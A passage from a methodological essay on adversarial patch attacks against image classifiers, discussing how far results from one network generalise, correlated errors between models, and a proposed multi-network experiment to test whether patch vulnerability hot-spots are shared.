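Attacking one network also gives an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 40% of the test images correctly classified, robust accuracy on those test images is at most 40%, because a better attack might leave fewer. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, which gives a tighter bound. If two attacks each fool a different 50 of 100 images, each alone gives a bound of 50%, but together they show that robust accuracy is zero. PatchMap's best-position rate combines attacks in the same way, counting each grid position as a separate attack.

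Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robustness, and no number of failed attacks can establish a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, though an attacker might find one quickly.

One network is enough to refute "no network has this weakness" if the attack stays within the claim's limits; a successful patch doesn't refute a claim about faint perturbations. One network can also refute "every network has this weakness", but this is harder, since a failed attack may simply have been too weak. Gu and colleagues' map of DeiT-Ti avoids that problem because their attack succeeded often in every part of the frame. DeiT-Ti is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every classifier is weakest in the centre, though it can't refute the claim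 that nearly every classifier is.

Comparisons within one network are also safe, and a few of them hold for all networks by logic alone. If an attacker optimises a patch for each image, a 50-pixel patch can contain the best 25-pixel patch and fill the rest with the photograph's own pixels, so its best possible success rate is never lower on any network. The size of the gain depends on the network. If the same fixed pattern is pasted on every photograph, the extra area can't match each photograph's pixels, so an experiment is needed even to find out which patch size works better.

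### Claims that need other networks

Ranking architectures requires more than one network. It also requires more than one attack strength, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert show in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). They attacked several versions of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained in different ways. Among four versions trained for robustness, the one with ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error (38%) when each pixel could change by 1/255, but the highest (92%) at 8/255.

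Risse and colleagues also prove that such reversals can be arbitrarily complicated. For any two sets of attack strengths that don't overlap, they show how to construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier does better at every strength in the first set and the other at every strength in the second. They recommend plotting the error at all strengths. Of 22 papers on robustness from three recent conferences, 12 reported results at only one strength.

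Someone who has to protect a particular system may reasonably care about only one attack strength. The ranking should then be reported with that strength, including the width for patches.

Two networks that both use the dog in a photograph can still be weak in different places, as the contrast between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti shows. A hot-spot therefore isn't necessarily a property of the images. The claim that it is can seem safer than a ranking, because the dog's position is a fact about the photograph and any competent network must use the dog.

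The claim that a defence works everywhere is the hardest to support, because it covers every attack as well as every network. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so these attacks may fail against a new defence for reasons a determined attacker could get around.

A mathematical proof of robustness could remove the need to try every attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available, but they noted in 2019 that proof methods often worked only on networks designed for them. The proofs also applied only to a specific set of images.

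### ResNet-50 as a model organism

Biologists learned a great deal about genetics from fruit flies without drawing a random sample of animals. A defender of single-network studies could say that ResNet-50 plays the same role in computer vision. It is familiar and takes little compute to run, and researchers have studied it so closely that they can trace a weakness to its cause.

The closest published support for this view comes from a debate in psychology. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that researchers can't generalise just by observing a phenomenon in many settings, and that they need a theory that explains what is general in it.

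A study that finds a mechanism can support claims about networks it didn't test. Alsallakh and colleagues traced the lopsided filters in ResNets to uneven padding, and that explanation predicts which other networks should have the problem. For example, researchers can rule out padding artefacts in a network without padding, and they don't need to survey 59 networks to do so.

A vulnerability map without a proposed mechanism shows where one network fails but gives no reason to expect another to fail in the same places. A proposed mechanism may also be wrong, as with the suggestion that VMamba is weak in the centre because its scans end there.

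The network studied must also have the parts that the general claim is about. Flies are useful for studying human genetics because flies and humans inherited many of the same genes. ResNet-50 has no attention layers, so studying it could not have revealed an attack on attention weights. It isn't even a safe model for other convolutional networks, since ConvNeXt-T, which is also convolutional, was far more robust when Malik and colleagues blanked out parts of the image. Biologists check findings from flies and mice in other species before relying on them, and results from ResNet-50 likewise need to be checked in other networks.

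### What a clean sweep shows

Suppose that a share *p* of the networks in some population is vulnerable, according to a test fixed in advance. A researcher draws *n* networks at random and finds that all of them are vulnerable. Each draw has probability *p* of giving a vulnerable network, so the probability of a clean sweep is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ vulnerable}) = p^n$$

If only half of the population were vulnerable, five out of five would happen about 3% of the time. A clean sweep of five is therefore evidence that the true share is higher than half. The 95% lower bound is the share at which the sweep would have exactly a 5% chance:

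$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any smaller share would make the observed result rarer than one in 20.

| Networks tested, all vulnerable | 95% lower bound on the vulnerable share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Testing a sample cannot raise the bound to 100%, so a claim about *all* networks needs either a test of the whole population or an argument for why the weakness must occur. One exception among ten tested networks lowers the bound from 74% to 61%, and with one exception, reaching a bound of 95% takes 93 networks instead of 59.

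The 5% for a single network may look absurdly low. It doesn't mean that the true share is probably near 5%, only that one result can't rule out a share that small. A researcher could start instead from the assumption that every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and update it by Bayes' rule. After *n* vulnerable networks out of *n*, the lower limit for the share becomes

$$0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

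This is 22% for one network and 76% for ten. The starting assumption matters a lot with one network but very little with ten. Someone with more background knowledge might reasonably start higher, for instance because white-box attacks have nearly always succeeded against undefended networks, but that confidence would come mostly from the earlier networks.

### Why a model library is not a random sample

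These bounds assume a random draw from a stated population. Researchers more often download networks from a public library, and their choice can be far from random. For example, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, took 69 ImageNet classifiers from the PyTorch Image Models library. They included only networks with a clean accuracy between 79% and 83%, and excluded any that used extra training data, distillation or an unusual input size.

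These filters suit a comparison of designs at similar accuracy. If all 69 networks shared a hot-spot, the formula would give a lower bound of 96%, but it would be wrong to apply that figure to vision models in general. The filters exclude CLIP and DINOv2, which use other training data. They also exclude the older torchvision ResNet-50 because its accuracy is only 76.1%.

An unfiltered library has a similar problem, since it contains whatever its maintainers chose to add. Popular designs appear many times with small changes, and the 69 networks include at least ten ResNets and close variants. A library also lists each checkpoint once, however many people use it. Researchers then tend to choose networks from the library that run easily with their attack code, and those may be easier to attack.

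Random sampling solves part of this problem. A researcher who lists networks and draws from the list at random can apply the bound to that list. Near-copies on the list don't invalidate the bound, because they are included in the share it describes. But the result doesn't extend to private models or future designs.

Deliberate selection can strengthen a claim. If a researcher picks the networks most likely to resist an attack and all of them are vulnerable, the evidence is stronger than the formula implies. Nobody can say how much stronger, because the formula doesn't apply to networks chosen this way.

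### Related networks count for less

When networks aren't chosen at random, researchers usually rely on variety and treat ten networks as ten pieces of evidence. But related networks can share a weakness for a reason that doesn't apply to others. For example, two networks may both have learned from ImageNet's centred photographs, or both have been trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles into pictures.

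Some networks are also related through their training. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one backbone start with the same weights, and distillation trains one network to imitate another. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), error rates on several datasets tended to rise and fall together when the researchers changed the foundation model (the large pretrained model they fine-tuned to produce the others).

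Shared training data can make two networks' errors more alike than shared architecture does. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet by their error consistency, which measures how much more often two networks make mistakes on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict. Consistency was somewhat higher within architecture families, but it was generally very high across them too. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Their errors were less consistent than those of two networks with different convolutional designs, both trained on ordinary ImageNet.

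A simple formula shows how much such dependence can matter. Suppose *n* measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

An average of independent measurements would have variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

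Ten networks with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent networks. Adding more networks with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Replacing 10 with the effective number, 1.8, in the formula for a clean sweep reduces the lower bound from 74% to about 19%. This is only a rough guide, because the effective number comes from the variance of an average, and a clean sweep is a different kind of result. The beta-binomial, a standard model for related yes-or-no outcomes, gives about 25% for the same ten networks and the same correlation. By either method, ten closely related networks give a smaller lower bound than three independent ones, which would give 37%.

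To see where extra networks help, suppose that the networks in a panel have a correlation of 0.8 within the same family and 0.3 across different families.

| Panel | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks from one family | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Five networks, one from each of five families | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Ten networks, two from each of five families | 0.36 | 2.4 |

The second network from each family doubles the cost of the experiment and adds almost nothing to this count.

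### How strongly models' errors correlate

Recent estimates of the effective number come mostly from language models, because developers often use a panel of them to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

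Other researchers have found similar dependence in other panels of judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026), in forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026), and among five models used to classify software (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, 2026).

| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
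| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |

The 1.2 follows from the correlation by the formula above. Adding judges to a panel increases the number of independent votes only slowly. In Kohli's experiment, the first five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and the other four added 0.22. With 16 judges from five families, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an effective number of 4.7.

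*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the sources of this dependence. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double the chance rate. In the larger set, with 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so the dependence may persist as models improve.

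These figures describe mistakes on the same questions, so they don't supply a value of ρ for patch attacks. The clean-sweep calculation depends on whether two networks tend to have or lack the same weakness, which none of these studies measured. The studies do show that a panel of models with different names and makers can provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### Similarity measured by attacks

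Hwang and colleagues measured something closer to shared vulnerability. They attacked each network with faint perturbations of the whole image and counted how often the attacks also worked on each of the others. Their similarity score for networks A and B is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left(100 \times \frac{t_{A\to B}+t_{B\to A}}{2}\right)$$

Here *t* is the transfer rate in each direction, on images that both networks classify correctly. Averaging the two rates hides any difference between them. A network compared with itself would score ln 100, or 4.61, if every attack succeeded.

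They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S several times in different ways and compared the results with the average score for all pairs of the 69 architectures. The percentages below are typical transfer rates, each converted back from an average score.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
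| Training regime, such as augmentation or supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average for different architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. A second seed therefore adds little variety, a new training regime adds more, and a new architecture adds the most. Hwang and colleagues conclude that designing a new architecture is a more efficient way to get a different model than retraining an old one.

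This seems to conflict with the finding that new training data changed ResNet-50's errors more than a new architecture did, but that experiment counted ordinary mistakes and this one counted successful attacks. Hwang and colleagues also excluded networks trained on extra datasets from the 69, so their comparison doesn't show how much variety new data would add. As the researchers acknowledge, the 69 networks also differ in their training, so the 2.73 doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone. A panel meant to represent vision models should probably vary both data and design.

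The results are also a reason not to choose a panel of networks by family name. When Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten clusters by similarity, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T was in the same cluster as the Swin Transformer, and ViT-B with 32-pixel tiles was in a different cluster from ViT-S and DeiT. The basic type of architecture contributed most to similarity, but the first layers and the input size mattered about as much as components such as the activation function.

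Some of the apparent effect of input size may come from resizing. Hwang and colleagues resized each attacked image when two networks took different input sizes, and Su and colleagues had found that resizing greatly weakens an attack. Networks that take 256-pixel images could look different from 224-pixel networks only because resizing weakens the attacks between them. An input size of 256 pixels is a defining feature of three of the ten clusters.

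The score also depends on how well attacks transfer, so it can't be used directly as ρ. Hwang and colleagues report that the scores correlate highly with those from other attacks, including Patch-Fool, which makes them more relevant to patches. But the score only weakly predicts how much two networks complement each other. Across 2,346 pairs, its correlation with the reduction in error from combining them was −0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

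### Why more photographs don't replace more networks

A study with one network and 50,000 photographs can mistakenly seem far more general than a study with ten networks and 200 photographs. Psychologists have argued about the same mistake for decades. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports that a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The data may be the same, but the second title makes a claim about all nouns and verbs, so the analysis has to allow for the possibility that other words would have given a different result.

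The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised the problem in the 1960s, and in 1973 Herbert Clark gave it its lasting name, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers routinely treated the people in a study as a random effect, meaning as a sample from a larger population, and included the variation between them in the margin of error. But they treated the words as a fixed effect, so their results applied only to the words in the experiment.

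The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with people and words and found that tests allowing for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Adding people makes the error worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation shrank the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

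In a patch study, the photographs correspond to the participants and the networks to the words. Let each score be the success rate in the centre minus the rate at the edge, and suppose it varies between networks with variance σ_N² and between photographs with variance σ_I². The remaining variance is σ_E². If a researcher tests *n* randomly drawn networks on the same *m* photographs, the average has variance

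$$\frac{\sigma_N^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

Using more photographs shrinks the last two terms but does not change the first. The table uses invented values of 10 points for σ_N and 50 for σ_I. It sets σ_E to zero, so all the variation between photographs is common to every network.

| Networks | Photographs | Standard error for the networks tested | Standard error for the population |
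|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Testing one network on 50,000 photographs instead of 2,000 makes the estimate for that network five times as precise but barely changes the uncertainty about other networks. Testing ten networks on 200 photographs each takes the same number of attacks as testing one on 2,000, and it cuts the error in the estimate for the population of networks by more than half.

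The table assumes that σ_N, the spread between networks, is known, but a researcher needs at least two networks to estimate it. The photographs, positions and patches tested on one network give no information about how far other networks might differ. PatchMap would still cover only one network if it had the full 19 billion placements.

### Is there a population to sample from?

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument from words to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists want to generalise over these too but rarely treat them as samples, so their written conclusions often go far beyond what their statistics support. The same could be said of a paper that tests one checkpoint but draws conclusions about "vision models".

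Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) reject this diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis*. They object that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, so researchers can't treat their chosen measures as a sample from it. They prefer the established approaches of trying to falsify or confirm a theory. Yarkoni had already answered an earlier review by Lakens in a post whose title summarizes his reply, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020).

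The objection has some force for neural networks. There is no list of all vision models, and next year's designs don't exist yet, so "95% of all vision models" has no clear meaning. But the problem is smaller than in psychology. Because checkpoints are files, a researcher can define a population such as "every ImageNet classifier in this library on this date" and sample from it at random. The resulting percentage would have a clear meaning, though only for that population.

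Lakens and colleagues prefer falsification, which suggests a different way to choose networks. Someone who claims that convolutional networks are weak in the centre because of how their receptive fields overlap should next test the convolutional network most likely to break the claim, perhaps one with much smaller receptive fields or one trained on photographs with off-centre subjects. If that network were not weak in the centre, the result would count against the theory more than ten more ResNets with the weakness would count for it. A random sample is better for estimating how common a weakness is, since hard cases would give a misleading percentage.

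## What would further networks have to show for a spatial weakness to count as shared?

Networks share a hot-spot if patches do unusual damage to all of them in the same places, and the match isn't explained by the photographs or by one particular patch. Nobody seems to have tested this across families of image classifiers. In the closest experiment, from *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) pasted one fixed pattern at every grid position on each of 100 photographs and compared face classifiers trained with four different loss functions. The best position varied between classifiers, but the areas where the pattern worked overlapped heavily.

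This makes shared hot-spots more plausible, though some of the overlap comes from the study's design. The researchers kept the pattern off the facial features, so every classifier's weak positions had to lie in the same remaining parts of the face. The study also compared training losses, so it can't show whether a convolutional network and a transformer would share weak positions. A study that could settle the question for ImageNet classifiers would need about 28 networks, 1,000 photographs and two kinds of patch.

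### Choosing the networks

If two networks of similar design share a hot-spot, the design could be the cause. The panel should therefore include networks that differ in the parts of the design that might affect where hot-spots appear.

| Network | First cuts the image into | Spreads information by | Combines positions by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Overlapping windows | Small convolutions, zero padding | Averaging |
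| ResNet-50, mirrored padding | Overlapping windows | Small convolutions, mirrored pixels at the border | Averaging |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4-pixel tiles | Larger convolutions, zero padding | Averaging |
| DeiT-S | 16-pixel tiles | Full attention | Class token |
| DeiT-S, average pooling | 16-pixel tiles | Full attention | Averaging |
| Swin-T | 4-pixel tiles | Attention in shifted windows | Averaging |
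| VMamba-T | Small tiles | Scans in several directions | Averaging |

The second ResNet-50 and the second DeiT-S each differ from the first in one part. For example, if ResNet-50's hot-spot moves when the padding uses mirrored pixels instead of zeros, then padding is at least partly responsible for the hot-spot's position.

How a network spreads information seems especially important, because it affects how far the damage from a patch on the object can reach. Karjauv found a contrast between Swin and ResNet-50 after masking the object, and a similar contrast appears in other designs. MaxViT combines attention in local blocks with attention across the whole image, and its share of images with the correct class somewhere in the background fell from 90% to 38%. On ConvNeXt, the share fell only from 55% to 35%.

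Each design should be trained both with and without CutMix, because CutMix alone can close a large gap in patch robustness. Training each combination from two random seeds gives 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 networks. Comparing the two seeds shows how closely two maps agree when the design and recipe are the same, which is the most agreement one could reasonably expect between families. Seven designs are still too few to estimate how common a hot-spot is among vision models.

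### Photographs and positions

The comparison should use only photographs that all 28 networks classify correctly before the attack. Otherwise two maps could differ just because they average over different photographs. This rule favours easy photographs, so the researcher should repeat each pairwise comparison on all the photographs that both networks classify correctly.

The photographs also need outlines of their objects, which are available in ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level object masks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 of its photographs to compare explanation methods on eight backbones. In those photographs, the object's bounding box covers 59% of the image on average, so two unrelated maps would both peak inside it about a third of the time and could seem to agree. The exact mask is a much stricter test because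 it covers only 18%.

Half the photographs should be cropped so that the object sits away from the middle. If every object were central, the area near the centre and the area covered by the object would be almost the same, and no statistical method could determine which of the two the networks' weakness was tied to.

The patch can move in steps of four pixels to limit computation, provided that the grid's starting point shifts by zero to three pixels in each direction from one photograph to the next. Across many photographs, the patch then falls in every possible alignment with a transformer's 16-pixel tiles, so any periodic variation caused by the tiles averages out and can't be mistaken for a hot-spot. Every network is tested at the same positions on a given photograph. A 50-pixel patch has up to 44 × 44 = 1,936 positions on this grid. Moving the patch one pixel at a time on a few photographs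 would show whether the coarser step misses anything.

### The same patch for all networks, and a new one for each

In the first condition, every network gets the same fixed patches, so a difference between maps can't come from the pattern. In the second, each network gets patches optimised on it, because a network that happened to resist the fixed patches would otherwise seem to have no weak places.

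*TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, shows that an apparent spatial weakness can depend on whether the patch is re-optimised for each location or only moved. Patches optimised separately for each corner of the image cut the robot's task success rate to zero in all four corners. When the researchers copied the top-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, the robot succeeded 93.5% to 95% of the time, about as often as with a random patch. Moving the patch without re-optimising it would therefore have made the top-left corner look like the only weak one.

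The network-specific patches should therefore work across the whole frame, which the researcher can achieve by drawing a new position uniformly at random at each optimisation step. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* reports that patches optimised this way lose little effectiveness wherever an attacker later puts them. The fixed patches should be made in the same way, on separate networks from every family. PatchMap's patches don't qualify, because Pintor and colleagues optimised them on three convolutional networks and kept them away from the borders.

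Even a patch made this way is a compromise between positions, so as a further check the researcher could optimise a separate patch at each of 49 positions on 100 photographs, using one network of each design.

The researcher should run a pilot to find a patch size that gives moderate attack success rates on most of the networks being compared. *TAPDreamer* found that enlarging the patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image cut the robot's success rate from 65.6% to 3.9%, while a random patch of the same size made little difference. Near such a threshold, a small change in size may take a patch from failing at almost every position to succeeding at almost every position, and in either case there is little spatial variation to compare between networks.

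### Controls for covering the object

The researcher should also move two unoptimised patches over the same grid: a plain grey square, which only hides part of the picture, and a patch of random colours, which adds something conspicuous. Subtracting the random patch's map from the adversarial patch's map leaves the part that depends on the optimised pattern.

The grey square isn't perfectly neutral either. In a photograph of a garden spider on its web, Karjauv covered the spider with a blank mask, and some patches of web that the network had labelled "spider web" switched to "garden spider". The same happened when a generative model removed the spider and the mask covered the empty spot, so the mask itself must have caused the switch. Using both a grey square and a random patch makes it less likely that a quirk of either one will distort the comparison.

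Two further controls are maps made without any network. One predicts damage only from the distance to the centre of the image, and the other from the number of object pixels the patch would cover. If these simple maps predict a network's weak positions as well as a second network's map does, the second network's map adds nothing to the prediction.

### Do the best positions carry over?

Suppose a researcher finds the best position for a patch on network A and tries it on network B. The success rate alone is hard to interpret, because some networks are fragile wherever the patch goes. A normalised score compares it with what a random position and B's own best position achieve:

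$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_B(\text{A's best position})-\mathrm{ASR}_B(\text{random position})}{\mathrm{ASR}_B(\text{B's best position})-\mathrm{ASR}_B(\text{random position})}$$

A score of 0 means A's best position works no better on B than a random one, and 1 means it works as well as B's own best position. The score can be negative, and it can differ from the score from B to A. The network-specific condition uses A's patch to find the position and B's own patch to test it, so only the location carries over.

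Many positions on a photograph may fool the network, so the researcher has to define "best". They can choose the position where the correct class's score is lowest relative to the highest score of any other class. This position fools the network if any position on the grid does.

PatchMap's figures give a sense of the scale. For the large Plate patch on ResNet-50, the position chosen by the segmentation rule of Kimhi and colleagues would score

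$$\frac{0.46-0.39}{0.84-0.39}\approx 0.16$$

This is approximate, since the 0.84 may come from different photographs. But if a rule based only on finding the object can score 0.16, the same score for ResNet-50's best positions on a transformer would be no evidence that the two networks share anything beyond relying on the object.

The score therefore needs its own points of comparison, as in this invented example.

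| Position of the patch on network B | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 0 |
| Chosen from the object mask | 40% | 0.2 |
| Best on network A | 55% | 0.5 |
| Best on B's twin, trained from another seed | 65% | 0.7 |
| Best on B | 80% | 1 |

Here A and B share a good deal of their spatial weakness. A's positions do much better than the object mask and come fairly close to what B's own twin achieves.

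The score becomes unstable when position hardly matters. If the success rate on B is 60% at random positions and 65% at the best position, an error of one percentage point in the transferred rate shifts the score by 0.2. A sensible rule is to report the score only when these two rates differ by at least ten percentage points.

### Comparing whole maps

Two networks can share a broad weak area and still differ in their most damaging position, as the face classifiers did. Spearman's rank correlation compares entire maps. It ranks the positions on each map from least to most damaging and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1, so it doesn't matter if one network is more fragile overall.

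Noise in the maps lowers the correlation. To estimate the noise in an averaged map, the researcher can split the photographs into two halves, make a map from each, and calculate how reliable the full map must be from how well the halves agree. The standard correction then divides the correlation between the maps by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

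With a raw correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, the corrected value is 0.75.

The object pushes the correlation up, because both networks may be weaker wherever the patch covers it. A partial correlation removes this shared influence. Suppose, as an invented example, that two maps correlate at 0.6 and that each correlates at 0.7 with the map predicted from the object mask:

$$r_{AB\cdot M}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AM}\,r_{BM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AM}^2)(1-r_{BM}^2)}}=\frac{0.6-0.49}{0.51}\approx 0.22$$

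Most of the apparent agreement came from the object. If the two maps also had reliabilities of 0.8, correcting all three correlations for noise before removing the object's effect would leave a correlation of about 0.35. Skipping the correction would therefore understate what the networks share. The same method can remove the effect of the map predicted from the image centre.

Drops this large happen with real data. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained small output layers on six frozen backbones to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. One backbone's predictions correlated at 0.62 with people's ratings. But people tended to give higher quality ratings to the images they found more authentic, and after the researchers controlled for quality, the correlation fell to 0.24. For another backbone,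 VGG-16, it fell from 0.54 to 0.01.

### What saliency and occlusion maps suggest so far

Several studies from 2026 compare which image regions different networks use as evidence. They are the closest thing to a comparison of vulnerability maps across network families, but they don't map vulnerability, since a patch could do damage in a region that the network normally ignores.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. Maps from ResNet-50 and a ViT had an average correlation of 0.74 on photographs of birds and 0.70 on faces, but only 0.22 on chest X-rays. Networks from different families can apparently use similar parts of one kind of image but different parts of another.

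The two networks' maps seem to agree beyond a shared focus on the bird. The study also recorded where people looked, which is a reasonable stand-in for the bird's position. ResNet-50's maps correlated at 0.74 with human gaze and the ViT's at 0.60. Controlling for gaze by putting these averages into the formula above gives a partial correlation of about 0.54 between the two networks' maps. This figure is rough because it uses averages over photographs instead of a separate value for each one.

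Vision Mamba's maps correlated with those of the other two networks at only about 0.16 on birds and close to zero on faces and X-rays. The network's design could be the reason, but so could the explanation methods, because Stefani and colleagues used a different one for each family of networks.

Using one method for every network doesn't fully solve this problem. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) applies Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, to both convolutional networks and transformers by arranging the transformer's tokens in a grid. But when Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++, its peak fell inside the box around the object on 97% of photographs for ResNet-50 and only 49% for ViT-B/16. A point picked at random would fall inside the box 61% of the time, so the low figure for ViT-B/16 probably reflects a failure of the method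 more than the parts of the image the transformer relies on.

Covering part of the image is a fairer test because it works the same way on every network. Nishankar and colleagues also slid a blank square across each photograph and recorded where it changed the prediction most. That position was inside the box around the object on 95% of photographs for ResNet-50, 78% for Swin-B, 76% for ViT-B/16 and 66% for MaxViT. Hiding the object therefore seems to matter more for some designs than others. But the backbones also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

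Re Depaolini and Hasson found even less agreement. They masked squares of three sizes around every pixel, and the average correlation between maps from different backbones was near zero, except for the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 (0.35). All six backbones were convolutional, so sharing a broad family did not guarantee similar maps. But they used a single trained version of each backbone for these maps and didn't measure the maps' reliability, so noise may explain part of the result. Their Grad-CAM maps agreed closely within a backbone, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, but only the small output layers had been retrained.

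The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of it involves an adversarial patch.

### Thresholds and what each outcome would mean

The researcher should fix the thresholds before making any maps, because with 28 networks, several patches and two ways of scoring, some comparison will almost certainly look impressive by chance. The following values are a matter of judgement, but they would be hard to change afterwards.

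| Measure, for each pair of families | Counts as shared | Counts as not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | Above the object-mask score, and at least half the score between seeds | No higher than the object-mask score |
| Map correlation, corrected for noise, with object and centre removed | At least 0.3 | Below 0.1 |

The whole 95% confidence interval should fall on the right side of each threshold, and any result in between is undecided. The researcher should also report every pair separately, because a high average could hide one family that shares nothing with the others.

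If maps from different families agree in both patch conditions, the networks share weak places. A common cause would then be worth looking for, and a defender could reasonably protect those places on an unmapped network, at least if it resembles the panel.

If the networks agreed only when tested with the fixed patches, that would show only that they respond alike to a particular pattern, perhaps because it looks like a plate only when it lands on a table. Defenders could use this against a known patch, but an attacker who made a new patch for the target network might succeed at other locations. Agreement only with network-specific patches would suggest that the fixed patches were too weak on some of the networks.

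Maps might also agree only within a family of networks. Earlier work makes this quite likely for patches remade at every position, since ResNet-18 is weakest in the centre and DeiT-Ti is about equally weak everywhere. The single-part variants would help find the cause. If the CutMix networks had similar maps whatever their design, training would be the better explanation.

Finally, the agreement might disappear once the object mask is removed. The networks would still be weak in the same places on a given photograph, but only because they all rely on the object. A segmentation network could then predict those places, and mapping a classifier's weaknesses would add little.

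### Cost and cheaper sampling

Each network would be tested on eight patterns: three fixed patches, three made for that network, a grey square and a random patch. Testing every pattern at 1,936 positions on 1,000 photographs with 28 networks would take about 434 million predictions, roughly three times as many as PatchMap. Re Depaolini and Hasson needed about two hours to mask one image at every pixel in three sizes on 60 networks, or about 1,250 predictions per second. At that speed, the maps would take about four days.

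Training the 28 networks would take about 25 times as much computation as making all their maps. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 100 epochs means processing 128 million images. Training on each image takes roughly as much computation as three predictions, so training one network takes about as much as 384 million predictions. Using public checkpoints would avoid most of this computation, but the networks would no longer have matched training recipes. A reasonable first step is to map one public checkpoint of each available design, and to train the matched networks only if the maps look similar enough to need explaining or different enough that the recipe might be the cause.

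The researcher could make averaged maps without trying every position, by dividing the frame into a 7 × 7 grid and trying one random position in each region on every photograph. This takes 49 predictions per photograph instead of 1,936, and the standard error in each region is still at most 1.6 percentage points.

Finding the best position on each photograph takes more work. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) uses a stepwise search that tries moving the patch up, down, left or right. Starting from the best of the 49 sampled positions would reduce the risk of stopping at a position that is only better than its neighbours. Testing every position on 100 photographs would show how often the search misses the best one.

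### Objections to the design

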